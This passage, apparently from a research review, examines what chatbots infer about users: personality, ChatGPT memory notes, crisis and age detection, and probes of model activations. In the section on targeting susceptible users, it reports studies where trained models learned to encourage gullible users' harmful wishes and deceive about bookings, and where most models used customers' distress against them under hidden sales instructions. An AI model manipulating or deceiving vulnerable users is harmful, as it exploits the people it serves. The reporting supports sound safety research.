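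The researchers sorted the chats by subject and trained classifiers on labelled chats to place users in one of three classes on each Big Five trait. They used RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model that is several hundred times smaller than Llama 3.3 70B and cannot hold a conversation. The results therefore show that some of these chats contain information about personality, but not how well ChatGPT would judge it.

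The classifiers did better than random guessing for several combinations of trait and subject, but not all. The clearest reported case is extraversion in chats about relationships and personal reflection, where accuracy was 44% higher than the baseline in relative terms. If the baseline was one third, as for random guessing among three equally common classes, accuracy was 48%, and the classifier still put more than half of the users in the wrong class.

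If the classes are the same size and scores are normally distributed, 48% accuracy corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. That would be similar to GPT-4's correlation for extraversion when a bot had asked questions to assess personality, and far above its correlation after chats with an ordinary assistant. But this is the best-known result among many combinations, and with enough combinations some will look good by chance.

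News reports disagree about which traits were easiest to infer. Desmarais reports accuracy of up to 61%, with the best results for agreeableness and emotional stability and the weakest for conscientiousness. RBC-Ukraine's *Your ChatGPT conversations may expose your personality, researchers warn* (2026) lists extraversion and neuroticism as the easiest, and adds that religious conversations revealed conscientiousness. Both may be right, because if most people fall into one class on a trait, accuracy can be high but barely better than the baseline. Conscientiousness could also be hard to infer overall but easier to infer from religious conversations.

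According to both reports, longer histories also gave better results. In the Facebook and interview studies, though, extra text helped at first but soon stopped helping. A longer chat history may help mainly because it is more likely to include a conversation about relationships or another revealing subject.

### What ChatGPT wrote down about its users

In these studies, researchers ran a separate model on users' chats. ChatGPT also records some conclusions of its own through its memory feature, which saves short notes about a user for use in later conversations. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined these notes in 80 donated histories from the collection described in *Bowling with ChatGPT*. They found 2,050 notes about 65 of the users and could trace each one to the message that triggered it.

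Only 4% of the entries followed an explicit request. The researchers searched the triggering messages for words such as "remember", "store" and "save", and counted an entry as initiated by ChatGPT if they found none. This method misses requests phrased differently, such as "from now on, answer in French", so the true share may be somewhat higher. Unrequested entries don't mean that ChatGPT acted against its settings, because OpenAI's documentation states that it may save useful details without a request, and users can review and delete them.

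Dash and colleagues classified 52% of the entries as psychological. Their definition covered seven kinds of mental state, including emotions, beliefs, intentions and knowledge. Desires, which included ordinary preferences and goals, were by far the most common, appearing in 73% of the psychological entries. "User likes Nirvana" therefore counts as psychological. Emotions appeared in 14% of the psychological entries, or about 7% of all entries. One entry recorded that the user had been feeling lonely despite having friends and family, and another recorded a fear of failure in career decisions.

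A post on X in October 2026 presented these results as proof that ChatGPT secretly writes a psychological profile of every user. Tech Times' *ChatGPT May Be Building Psychological Profiles of Everyday Users Behind the Scenes* (2026) reproduces the post but points out that the percentages are shares of entries in this dataset, not of users affected. Most of the published examples are more like lists of projects, wishes and circumstances than personality assessments.

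To separate inference from mere note-taking, the researchers had GPT-4o compare every entry with the user's messages and earlier entries:

| GPT-4o's rating of the entry | Share of entries |
|---|---|
| Directly stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported or contradicted | 4% |

So at most about a quarter of the entries went beyond what the user had said. One user had asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy during the day, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels by changing his diet. GPT-4o rated this as a logical inference. It rated the entry about Nirvana as weakly supported. That user had written only "Give me bands like Nirvana" and may have been looking for music for a friend.

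Some entries rated as unsupported were probably correct, because GPT-4o saw only the typed messages. A user who uploads a CV and asks for a cover letter, for example, has given ChatGPT their name without typing it. A wrong entry could also have looked well supported if it was based on an earlier wrong entry, because the comparison included earlier memories.

The researchers' figure of 84% for entries "directly grounded" in users' text is weaker evidence of accuracy, because it measures how many of an entry's words appear somewhere in the user's messages or previous memories. For example, two of the three words in "User hates Nirvana" could easily appear in the history of a user who loves the band.

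GPT-4o labeled 28% of the entries as containing personal data as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in specially protected categories, most often health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was not supposed to save sensitive information on its own initiative, yet 35% of participants had a health-related entry. Human annotators agreed with GPT-4o on 74% of these legal labels, compared with 93% of the psychological ones, so the legal labels are less reliable.

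A larger but less careful analysis found broadly similar results. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, by Garimella, used GPT-5 to label 12,112 memories from 766 donors in several countries. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. About 65% contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. But 23 memories contained medical records, some with drug names and doses, and 703 identified people other than the user, such as children, colleagues and former partners. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass and warns that some of the results may be wrong.

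Saved memories are unusual because users can read them. Each is a conclusion that ChatGPT put into words and can reuse months after the original conversation. But they are an incomplete record of its model of the user, because a cue in the current conversation can influence a reply without being saved, and ChatGPT may ignore a saved memory when it answers.

### How the memory feature has changed

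Dash and colleagues studied saved memories, which OpenAI introduced in April 2024. These are notes that ChatGPT wrote one at a time during a conversation. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes them as things "you've asked it to remember", although the donated histories contain very few such requests. In April 2025, OpenAI added a second type of memory, which the same page describes as "insights ChatGPT gathers from past chats".

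The newer kind of memory can contain much broader conclusions. *What LLMs Know About Their Users* (Schneier, 2025) reproduces part of a profile that ChatGPT produced from someone's past chats. The profile describes a user who "frequently cross-validates information" and who sometimes takes a playful or theatrical tone but always expects practical answers. These generalisations about how a person usually behaves are closer to trait inferences than a note about a favourite band is. Dash and colleagues searched only for saved entries, so their figures don't include profiles of this kind.

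OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that now reads across many conversations, combines what it finds and updates it over time. For example, it can update a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to say that the user went there. OpenAI began introducing this version to paying users in the United States on 4 June 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, sorted into categories such as work, hobbies and travel. They can correct an item or tell ChatGPT not to mention it again, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you*.

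The summary makes it easier for users to notice a wrong conclusion. It doesn't necessarily show everything, according to an OpenAI help page cited in a reply to chiemi_baba in the OpenAI forum thread *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?* Researchers could compare an old entry such as "User likes Nirvana" with the one message that had triggered it, but a conclusion drawn from hundreds of conversations has no single source to check.

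## Detecting vulnerable users: distress, dependence and age

Donated chat histories provide little information about the users whom a wrong inference could harm most, because people in crisis are unlikely to sign up for a study. Research on these users relies mostly on simulated conversations and figures that companies publish about their own products.

Studies use "vulnerable" for several conditions. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers suicidal thinking, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, such as a false belief that strangers are sending coded messages. Mania is a period of unusually high energy and confidence, often with little sleep and reckless decisions. OpenAI considers reliance a concern when attachment to ChatGPT seems to come at the expense of a user's relationships,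 wellbeing or obligations. Companies also give minors extra protection, whatever their state of mind.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) rated users' vulnerability in conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on a broader, four-level scale. The levels are "none" (the user seems stable), "mild" (manageable stress), "moderate" (acute distress or a major upheaval) and "severe" (a crisis or another situation in which the user's judgement seems badly impaired). A recently bereaved user could count as vulnerable on this scale without showing any of the signs that OpenAI counts.

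### Why reliable labels are scarce

Researchers can't ethically recruit people in acute crisis and leave them with a chatbot that may make things worse, whereas they can get a personality score from anyone willing to spend ten minutes on a questionnaire. Finding people in crisis by random sampling would also be very inefficient. If 0.15% of users were in crisis, it would take a sample of almost 67,000 to find 100 of them.

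Self-report is also less reliable here than for ordinary emotions. People in a manic or psychotic episode often don't believe they are ill, and people who are planning suicide may hide it. A company sees what its users type but rarely learns what happened to them afterwards.

Nearly all labels of distress therefore come from observers, which are often language models. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rate the conversations, and they report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every label except "severe". The figure is therefore little help in judging how well the model identifies the most vulnerable users.

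Age, unlike distress or dependence, has a definite value that an identity document can confirm. But most users never show one, and a teenager can enter a false date of birth.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very good detector produces mostly false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose that 0.15% of a chatbot's users are in crisis, and that a detector finds 95% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among 100,000 users, 150 are in crisis, and the detector finds about 143 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the other 99,850, so only about one alarm in eight is correct.

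The general formula is

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of users in crisis and f is the share of other users whom the detector wrongly flags. In the example, precision is 0.125 and the F1 score is 0.22. For half the alarms to be right, f would have to fall from 1% to about 0.14%.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to measure how common crises are. The detector in the example flags 1.1% of users, over seven times the true share. A company that wants to publish a prevalence figure must correct for false alarms, and a small error in the correction can change the result considerably.

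The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm triggers. A user can dismiss a banner with a helpline number in a second. A message to a teenager's parents can reveal something private and damage trust, and a visit from the police can be dangerous. A detector with a precision of one in eight may be good enough to trigger a banner but not a police visit.

### Simulated users with psychiatric vulnerabilities

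Researchers can't experiment on people in crisis, so they use language models to play the users. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 played 30 kinds of user. Each combined one of five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder or insecure attachment) with one of six aims, such as having a belief confirmed, getting help with a risky plan or becoming close to the chatbot. Three clinical psychiatrists developed the profiles.

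Each simulated user talked to each of nine chatbots three times, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. The model playing the user was also instructed to try to elicit unsafe replies, and could end the conversation once it succeeded. A separate model scored the replies on 13 dimensions related to mental health. The main one, "concerning behaviour", ran from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

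Scores, where lower is better, were highest for users with psychosis and mania and lowest for those with obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they rose as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 and GPT-5, the next best, 3.0, while Grok 4 scored worst. Newer versions generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for Grok. An audit with GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge also ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 best, so its lead probably doesn't come from using Claude as the judge.

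The audit measured how harmful the replies were, not how often chatbots recognised a vulnerability. It does show that their behaviour varied with the user, since simulated healthy adults with the same six aims received less concerning replies. This need not mean that the chatbots treated vulnerable people worse. The same warm agreement may be harmless for a healthy user with a business idea and harmful for a manic one, so a chatbot can fail simply by not adjusting to the user.

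This audit is stronger than most because 27 clinicians checked the scores, giving 488 ratings of individual exchanges. Their ratings correlated with the automated judge's at 0.49 and with one another's at only 0.41. If 0.41 is the reliability of a single clinician's rating, even a perfect judge's scores could correlate with that rating at no more than about 0.64. The automated judge therefore does about as well as another clinician, but clinical validation here doesn't mean that clinicians agree on what is harmful.

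The clinicians rated the conversations' realism 4.15 out of 5 on average and called only 1% clearly artificial. However, they were judging whether an exchange could have happened, not whether such exchanges are typical. Users instructed to provoke failures will find more of them than ordinary users do. Weilnhammer and colleagues also accessed the chatbots through developer interfaces, without the instructions, filters and memories that the consumer products add.

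### Simulated suicidal crises on companion apps

Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, tested the public products and measured recognition directly. They tested four general chatbots and four designed for companionship: Replika and three characters on Character.AI. Google's Gemma 3 27B simulated six users, from teenagers to an elderly widow, who wrote in a way typical of Singapore. Each user had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with an explicit plan. Each version had ten 20-turn conversations with each chatbot, for a total of 960 conversations.

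GPT-5.4 judged every reply, counting it as recognising the risk if it matched the seriousness of what the user had disclosed. A conversation counted as recognised if at least 60% of the replies to risky messages met this standard and the chatbot had not entirely missed any message about a plan or an attempt. GPT-5.4 also counted instances of nine kinds of harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a plan or presenting the chatbot as a substitute for professional care. The table's last column gives the share of conversations with at least five instances.

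| Chatbot | Risk recognised, suicidal thoughts | Risk recognised, explicit plan | Five or more harmful instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 97% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 77% | 10% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% | 83% |
| Character.AI, three characters | 62–88% | 17–28% | 85–93% |

The scoring may partly explain why recognition, surprisingly, fell when the danger became more explicit. One overlooked message about a plan is enough to lower a conversation from "recognised" to "partially recognised", and conversations without a plan contain few or no such messages. On Character.AI, partial recognition rose as full recognition fell. But results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini hardly changed under the same rule, so the scoring can't explain all the differences between products.

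Six experts approved most of the definitions in the scoring guide but did not rate the conversations, so the results depend on GPT-5.4's judgements, which may favour replies in the style of OpenAI's models. Two of the six also rejected the original definition of "substituting professional care", which Liao and colleagues then revised. That behaviour increased more than any other harmful behaviour on the companion apps when users had a plan.

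A more basic limit is that every simulated user was at risk, so a chatbot that treated everybody as suicidal would have had a perfect recognition rate. The study roughly measures recall but not precision, and it can't show how often the same products would mistake a user who is writing a crime novel or has had a bad day for one at risk. Simulated users may also express distress more clearly and consistently than real ones, and no simulation can show whether a reply would have helped or harmed a person.

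### Recognising a crisis and responding safely

Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of all its conversations but produced at least five harmful instances in 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 recognised it in 88% and produced that many harmful instances in only 10%. Among the four general chatbots, the correlation between recognition and harmful replies was −0.17. This supports only a weak link, although Liao and colleagues conclude that recognition and safer replies "moved together" in these chatbots.

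The companion apps did poorly at both recognising risk and responding to it. Their recognition rates over the two stages were between 44 and 58%, and harmful replies remained common even after they had recognised the risk. Their replies were often attentive and non-judgemental, but they referred users with suicidal thoughts to crisis services far less often than the general chatbots did (5% compared with 83%). More accurate detection of distress would not be enough if an app then keeps a suicidal user talking instead of directing them to help.

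Even the recognition score depends on what a chatbot writes. If a reply ignores the danger, the judge marks the risk as missed, although the model may have represented it internally without that affecting the answer. Researchers would have to examine the model's activations to tell whether it failed to recognize the risk or recognized it but didn't address it.

Anthropic reported in December 2025 that, in its own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single requests that involved a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 86% of longer simulated conversations. For the older Opus 4.1, the figures were 97.2% and 56%. A high score on isolated messages is weak evidence that a model will handle a crisis that develops gradually. In a long conversation, the model has to notice when the context has changed the meaning of an innocent-looking question, and depart from the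 tone it has set so far.

### Models that learned to target susceptible users

A model's ability to recognise vulnerable users can be dangerous if its training rewards exploiting them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* how ordinary training could do this. They had Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model with safety training, talk to simulated users who rated its replies. They then trained it to give more replies like the well-rated ones and fewer like the badly rated ones, and repeated the process with the updated model.

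In one setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. Most gave good ratings for sound advice, but a minority, whose background notes implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, gave good ratings when it encouraged the wish. The chatbot could get the highest ratings only by treating the two groups differently. It learned to encourage the susceptible users while still advising everyone else properly, even when the susceptible users made up just 2% of the total.

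Williams and colleagues report that the result held regardless of how exactly the groups' backgrounds differed, and even when they did not tell the model that some users were gullible. The model seems to have needed only something in the text that predicted the ratings, not an understanding of vulnerability.

Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem, because the model behaved normally with almost everyone. Adding ordinary safety data to the training mixture did little to prevent it, even when that data made up as much as 75% of the total. Using another model to filter out harmful examples worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, filtering led the model to try subtly to talk users out of booking instead of lying that their bookings had succeeded.

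The experiment used simulated users, simulated ratings and a model that is now very old. It shows that this kind of training can teach a model to target people, but not that any company's product does so.

### What later studies add

Sharma and colleagues have since studied this incentive in real use, looking for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over value judgements or personal decisions that should be the user's own. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with a moderate or severe potential for this received more approval than average. Real users therefore do seem to give the kind of ratings that Williams and colleagues had to simulate, at least among people who click the rating buttons. The study gives no evidence that Claude learned to seek out such users.

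Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, found that language models can exploit vulnerable people without being specially trained to do so. They gave 15 models the role of a company's chat assistant and a hidden instruction to steer customers towards an option that the model would not normally recommend. In one case, an airline customer could choose between a $420 refund and a $150 voucher. The assistant always recommended the refund when it didn't have the instruction, but when it did, it used the customer's lack of money as an argument for the voucher.

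Each customer stated either a vulnerability ("Money is extremely tight for me right now") or its opposite ("Money is not an issue for me right now"). The researchers counted how often replies used this statement to push the company's option, and calculated

targeting = (increase for vulnerable customers) − (increase for the others)

where each increase compares replies with and without the hidden instruction. If the rate rose from 2% to 20% for customers short of money and from 1% to 9% for the rest, targeting would be 10 percentage points. The subtraction removes the general effect of giving the assistant a sales target.

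Twelve of the 15 models used distress or lack of money in this way. Targeting averaged 6.7 points for distress and 10.4 for lack of money across the nine openly available models, and reached 19.4 and 21.6 in the newest Gemini model tested. Models don't exploit every weakness, since they made less use of a customer's lack of knowledge than of a customer's expertise. The behaviour also seems avoidable, because two recent OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-6.1-sol, showed no significant targeting, and GPT-6.1-sol almost never followed the hidden instruction.

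The study shows that many current models will use information about a user's weakness against that user if a business asks them to. These customers disclosed their vulnerability explicitly, in a single message, so the study doesn't test whether a model would act on distress inferred from implicit cues. It also didn't measure whether real customers would follow the advice.

### What OpenAI reports about its users

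In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how often users of ChatGPT show signs of a mental health emergency or unhealthy attachment.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment | 0.15% | 0.03% |

ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. The categories overlap, so the rows can't be added together. In the suicide row, the 0.15% of users includes only those who showed explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

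OpenAI calls these initial estimates and warns that they may change substantially as its definitions and methods improve. It also acknowledges the trade-off described above, noting that even a very accurate test for a rare disease may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It does not state its detector's precision or recall, so outsiders can't tell whether 0.15% is more likely to be an underestimate or an overestimate.

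More recently, Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 and found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300. Because this is a share of conversations rather than users, and uses a broader definition than the ChatGPT figure, it doesn't show that Claude's users are in crisis more often than ChatGPT's. Also, if the rating model had wrongly placed just one in 1,000 conversations in the severe category, those false alarms would account for almost a third of the total.

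OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a change in how ChatGPT detects danger, but contains no new prevalence figures. A separate model now writes short "safety summaries" when a conversation contains signs of suicide risk or possible violence. ChatGPT can use them in later conversations to interpret questions that may look harmless on their own. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and separately from the memory that personalizes replies.

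In OpenAI's difficult tests, the share of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 50% in long conversations and by 39% across several conversations. The company doesn't give the earlier rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60% or from 60 to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error such as a false note that someone was suicidal could make ChatGPT treat their later questions as suspicious.

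### Anthropic's classifier and ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Anthropic uses a small separate model to scan conversations in its Claude app for suicide and self-harm. When the model flags a conversation, the app shows a banner with helplines and other support. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the banner doesn't come from Claude. The two models' assessments can therefore differ, and a user might see the banner next to a reply in which Claude misses the danger.

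According to Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm, the classifier responds to fiction centred on these subjects and to people who want to help someone else, as well as to suicidal users. Showing the banner to a novelist is therefore correct for Anthropic's purposes, but it would be a false alarm if the aim were to infer the user's own state. Anthropic says it would rather offer support when it isn't needed than miss someone who could use it, which is a sensible choice for a banner that users can dismiss. Like OpenAI, Anthropic has published scores for its chatbot's replies but no precision or recall for its detector.

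OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's and says it notifies them in limited high-risk situations. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media published in October 2026, tested these alerts with more than a dozen new linked accounts. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some of these conversations lasted up to an hour.

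Alerts did arrive for accounts with weeks of conversations on such subjects. The institute concludes that alerts depend more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is. Relying on history would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss a teenager who mentions a plan on the first day. The tests don't show whether the detector failed to recognise the danger or recognised it but stayed below OpenAI's threshold for telling a parent. OpenAI gave the first kind of explanation for earlier failures to block harmful content, saying that its classifier had usually underestimated how severe the content was.

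ChatGPT's replies to simulated teenagers were also unreliable. After OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers, the chatbot failed to make more than one in four of the crisis-support referrals that the institute considered necessary.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

ChatGPT also estimates whether users are under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the system in January and listed its signals: the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, and patterns of use over time. The current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics users talk about.

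The age estimate therefore draws on more than the conversation. Someone who writes mostly after school hours and has a new account may look young before the system considers any of their messages. OpenAI has not published how much each signal contributes, so even if the system were very accurate, we could not tell how well age can be inferred from what people write. In the donated histories, a language model that read only the messages was not much better than a conventional classifier at guessing age brackets.

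If the system estimates that a user is under 18, it moves the account to a version with stricter limits on violent, sexual and other sensitive content. This version has been called ChatGPT for Teens since August 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that users are placed in it automatically, whether their age is estimated or self-reported. The estimate can override the date of birth on an adult's account, and when the age is uncertain, the system uses the more protective version.

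Adults wrongly treated as minors can appeal through Persona, an outside company that checks a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. OpenAI says that Persona deletes the images within seven days and that OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. After a successful check, OpenAI stops predicting that user's age. To correct a wrong inference, an adult must therefore give another company information that may be more sensitive than anything they typed into the chat.

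Rarity is a smaller problem for detecting minors than for detecting suicidal crises. If 10% of accounts belonged to minors, about 91% of the alarms from the hypothetical detector in the base-rate example would be correct. But ChatGPT now has over a billion weekly users, so under the same assumption, wrongly flagging 1% of adults would affect about nine million people.

OpenAI acknowledges that age prediction "is not perfect" but has published no accuracy figure. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers registered accounts as adults and used them over many days, but none of the accounts switched to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. In those cases, the system that controls the account did not act on an age the user had explicitly disclosed.

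This test may underestimate how well the system works for real teenagers, since adults running test accounts probably don't reproduce a teenager's habits over several months. But the test shows that a clear statement of age is not always enough. Anthropic, which requires users to be at least 18, reports that its classifiers flag users who say they are younger, and that it reviews those accounts and disables the ones it confirms belong to minors. In December 2025 it was also developing a classifier to detect subtler signs of a user's age.

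Appeals can't show the full error rate of age-prediction systems, because an adult who loses features after being mistaken for a minor has a reason to complain, but a 15-year-old whom ChatGPT treats as an adult usually doesn't. To measure both kinds of error, OpenAI would need to verify the ages of a sample of users chosen regardless of what its system predicted.

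## Linear probes for user attributes in model activations

A linear probe reads a model's activations, so it might reveal inferences about a user that the model makes but that don't affect its replies. Outside researchers can't see the activations of ChatGPT or Claude, so nearly all probing studies use smaller models that anyone can download.

### How researchers train a probe

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, trained the best-known probes of this kind. They wanted to show people, in a panel beside the chat, what a chatbot had inferred about them. Their probes predicted users' age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B, a Meta model from 2023.

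Training a probe requires conversations with known labels. Chen's team found no suitable collection of real chats, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 conversations, with an average of 7.5 turns. Each prompt gave the user an attribute, such as being male, and asked for a conversation that reflected it. That attribute became the conversation's label. As a check, GPT-4 guessed the attributes from the conversations. It agreed with the label in 95% of cases for socio-economic status, 93% for gender and 88% for age. There is no figure for education, because GPT-4 couldn't determine it unless the user stated it.

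The next step is to record activations at a particular layer and token. The researchers added an unfinished sentence after the user's last message, such as "I think the gender of this user is", and recorded the activations at its final word, where the model is about to name a gender. Each layer produces 5,120 activation values at that word.

They then fitted a classifier to these numbers:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀x₅₁₂₀

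Here the x values are the activations, the w values are the weights, and p is the estimated probability that the user belongs to a group. A total of z = 0 gives p = 0.50, z = 2 gives 0.88 and z = −2 gives 0.12. Training adjusts the weights until p is high for conversations with the label and low for the others. It also penalises large weights, because a classifier with 5,120 weights and a few thousand examples could otherwise fit accidental patterns. Each of the four age groups had its own probe, trained to separate it from the other three.

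The researchers tested the probes on the 20% of conversations held out from training, between 480 and 900 for each attribute. They trained a probe at every layer and reported the best one. This makes the scores slightly too high, because they picked the best layer using the same conversations they tested on.

The probes that used the added sentence, which the paper calls reading probes, had accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. The control probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message, without the added sentence, and had accuracies of 0.91 to 0.96.

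Chen and colleagues argued that the probes were not simply picking up the raw text, because accuracy generally rose in deeper layers. This is weak evidence. The word "is" at the end of the added sentence is the same in every conversation, so its activations contain nothing about the user before the first layer. Later layers bring in information from earlier words. Accuracy would therefore rise with depth even if those layers brought in only a few telltale words.

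### What word counts achieve on the same conversations

In October 2026, Garg trained a conventional classifier on the same role-played conversations to test how much of the probes' accuracy the wording alone could explain. The classifier used only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Word and letter counts | Reading probe | Control probe | U for reading probe |
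|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.11 |
| Gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Education | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | −0.24 |
| Socio-economic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The word-count score is the floor. The ceiling is the best score that anything could reach from the full conversation, and the gap between floor and ceiling is the headroom. Only within the headroom can a probe show that the model has computed something beyond the simple counts. The last column gives the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

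U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For gender, with a ceiling of 1, U is (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25. Garg's figure of 0.27 comes from less heavily rounded scores. The probe therefore seems to close about a quarter of the gap between the word-count score and a perfect score. However, a difference of 0.02 is about ten of the 480 test conversations, and the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.89 to 0.94 would put U anywhere between 0 and about 0.45. A negative U, as for education, means the probe did worse than word counts.

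The ceiling is uncertain too. Garg set it to 1 because there was no way to estimate it, and a lower ceiling would raise any positive U. For instance, if the highest possible accuracy for gender were 0.96, U would be 0.50. When the gap between floor and ceiling is this small, the raw scores are a better guide than U. Every reading probe scored within the floor's confidence interval, and every control probe scored below the floor.

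The word-count classifier matched the age label in 98% of conversations, ten percentage points more than GPT-4. A program that counts words is unlikely to be better than GPT-4 at recognizing real signs of age, so it had probably learned how GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write a "child" or an "older adult". Garg also found that accuracy fell to 88% for age, 90% for socio-economic status and 76% for gender when the classifier was trained only on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, which supports this explanation. A probe trained on conversations from both models can pick up the same stylistic habits.

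Garg concludes that the published accuracies "can neither establish nor rule out" that the model represents its user's attributes. If a user mentions retirement and grandchildren, the words reveal the user's age, but the model may well represent it too. The conversations can't show whether a probe is detecting the words or the model's representation of the user, because their writers were instructed to make the attribute evident.

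Other probes do much better than baselines that use only the text. A probe on Llama-2's activations predicts where in the world a named place lies with an R² (the share of variance explained) of up to 0.91, compared with 0.61 for a baseline that uses the letters in the name. For places within New York City, the best probe reaches only 0.36, barely above the baseline of 0.33. Another probe was trained to recognise true statements about which of two numbers is larger, then judged Spanish–English translations with 97% accuracy. A baseline that used word counts did no better than chance, because the wording it learned from number comparisons was useless for translations. A convincing test for user attributes would similarly train the probe on one kind of evidence and test it on another.

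### From stated attributes to stereotyped cues

Neplenbroek and colleagues ran such a test in 2025. They objected that the attribute appears in the role-played data mostly through the stereotypes of the model that wrote the conversation, so they couldn't isolate the effect of stereotypes on the model that reads it. They instead built 14,000 conversations from templates. Each has an introduction that either states the user's attribute or doesn't, then six questions that mention either neutral items, such as bread and water, or items stereotypically associated with one of 12 groups defined by age, gender, race or socio-economic status.

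The probes were trained only on the introductions, including some with no personal information, which formed a separate class. Probes on all three models (Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B) reached perfect accuracy by the middle layers, which is unsurprising when the answer is in the text. The results after one, three and six questions are more interesting because the introductions mention neither miso soup nor beer, so a classifier based on their word counts would have had almost no useful information.

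At the end of conversations about items stereotyped as Asian, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of cases, compared with 7.4% after neutral items. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and 0%. When users asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But when a user who had mentioned stereotypically Asian items asked for a story about a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

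Stating the attribute only partly prevented stereotyped predictions. For white users, non-binary users and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group in 56 to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24 to 39%. Llama's probe matched stated attributes more often, but it still predicted the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

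Some of these readings may be artefacts. The age probes for Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" even in neutral conversations, such as those about bread. The probes had been trained on short introductions, which differ from longer conversations. Comparing stereotyped with neutral conversations removes much of this problem. The researchers also used a method that requires no probe. They added text such as "I think the race of this user is" and compared the surprisal of each group's name, which is higher when the model gives the name a lower probability. This also showed a significant influence of stereotypes. The size of the effect is harder to generalise to everyday use, because few people mention six things in a row that all fit the same stereotype.

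### Names, jobs and tastes

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used the same basic design with binary attributes: male or female, Black or white, rich or poor. They probed Magistral 24B from France, Qwen3 14B from China, and GPT-OSS 20B and OLMo2-1B from the United States. They recorded activations at the end of the user's message without adding a sentence about the user, so no such sentence could have prompted the inference. They also translated a quarter of their prompts into ten other languages to keep the probes from relying on English words.

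The probes' AUC on explicit statements exceeded 0.98 for the three larger models and 0.92 for OLMo. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random member of the target group higher than a random person outside it, so guessing would give 0.5. The next test used messages in which users gave only a name. Magistral's AUC was 0.99 for the gender that American census records associate with a first name, and 0.98 for the race they associate with a surname.

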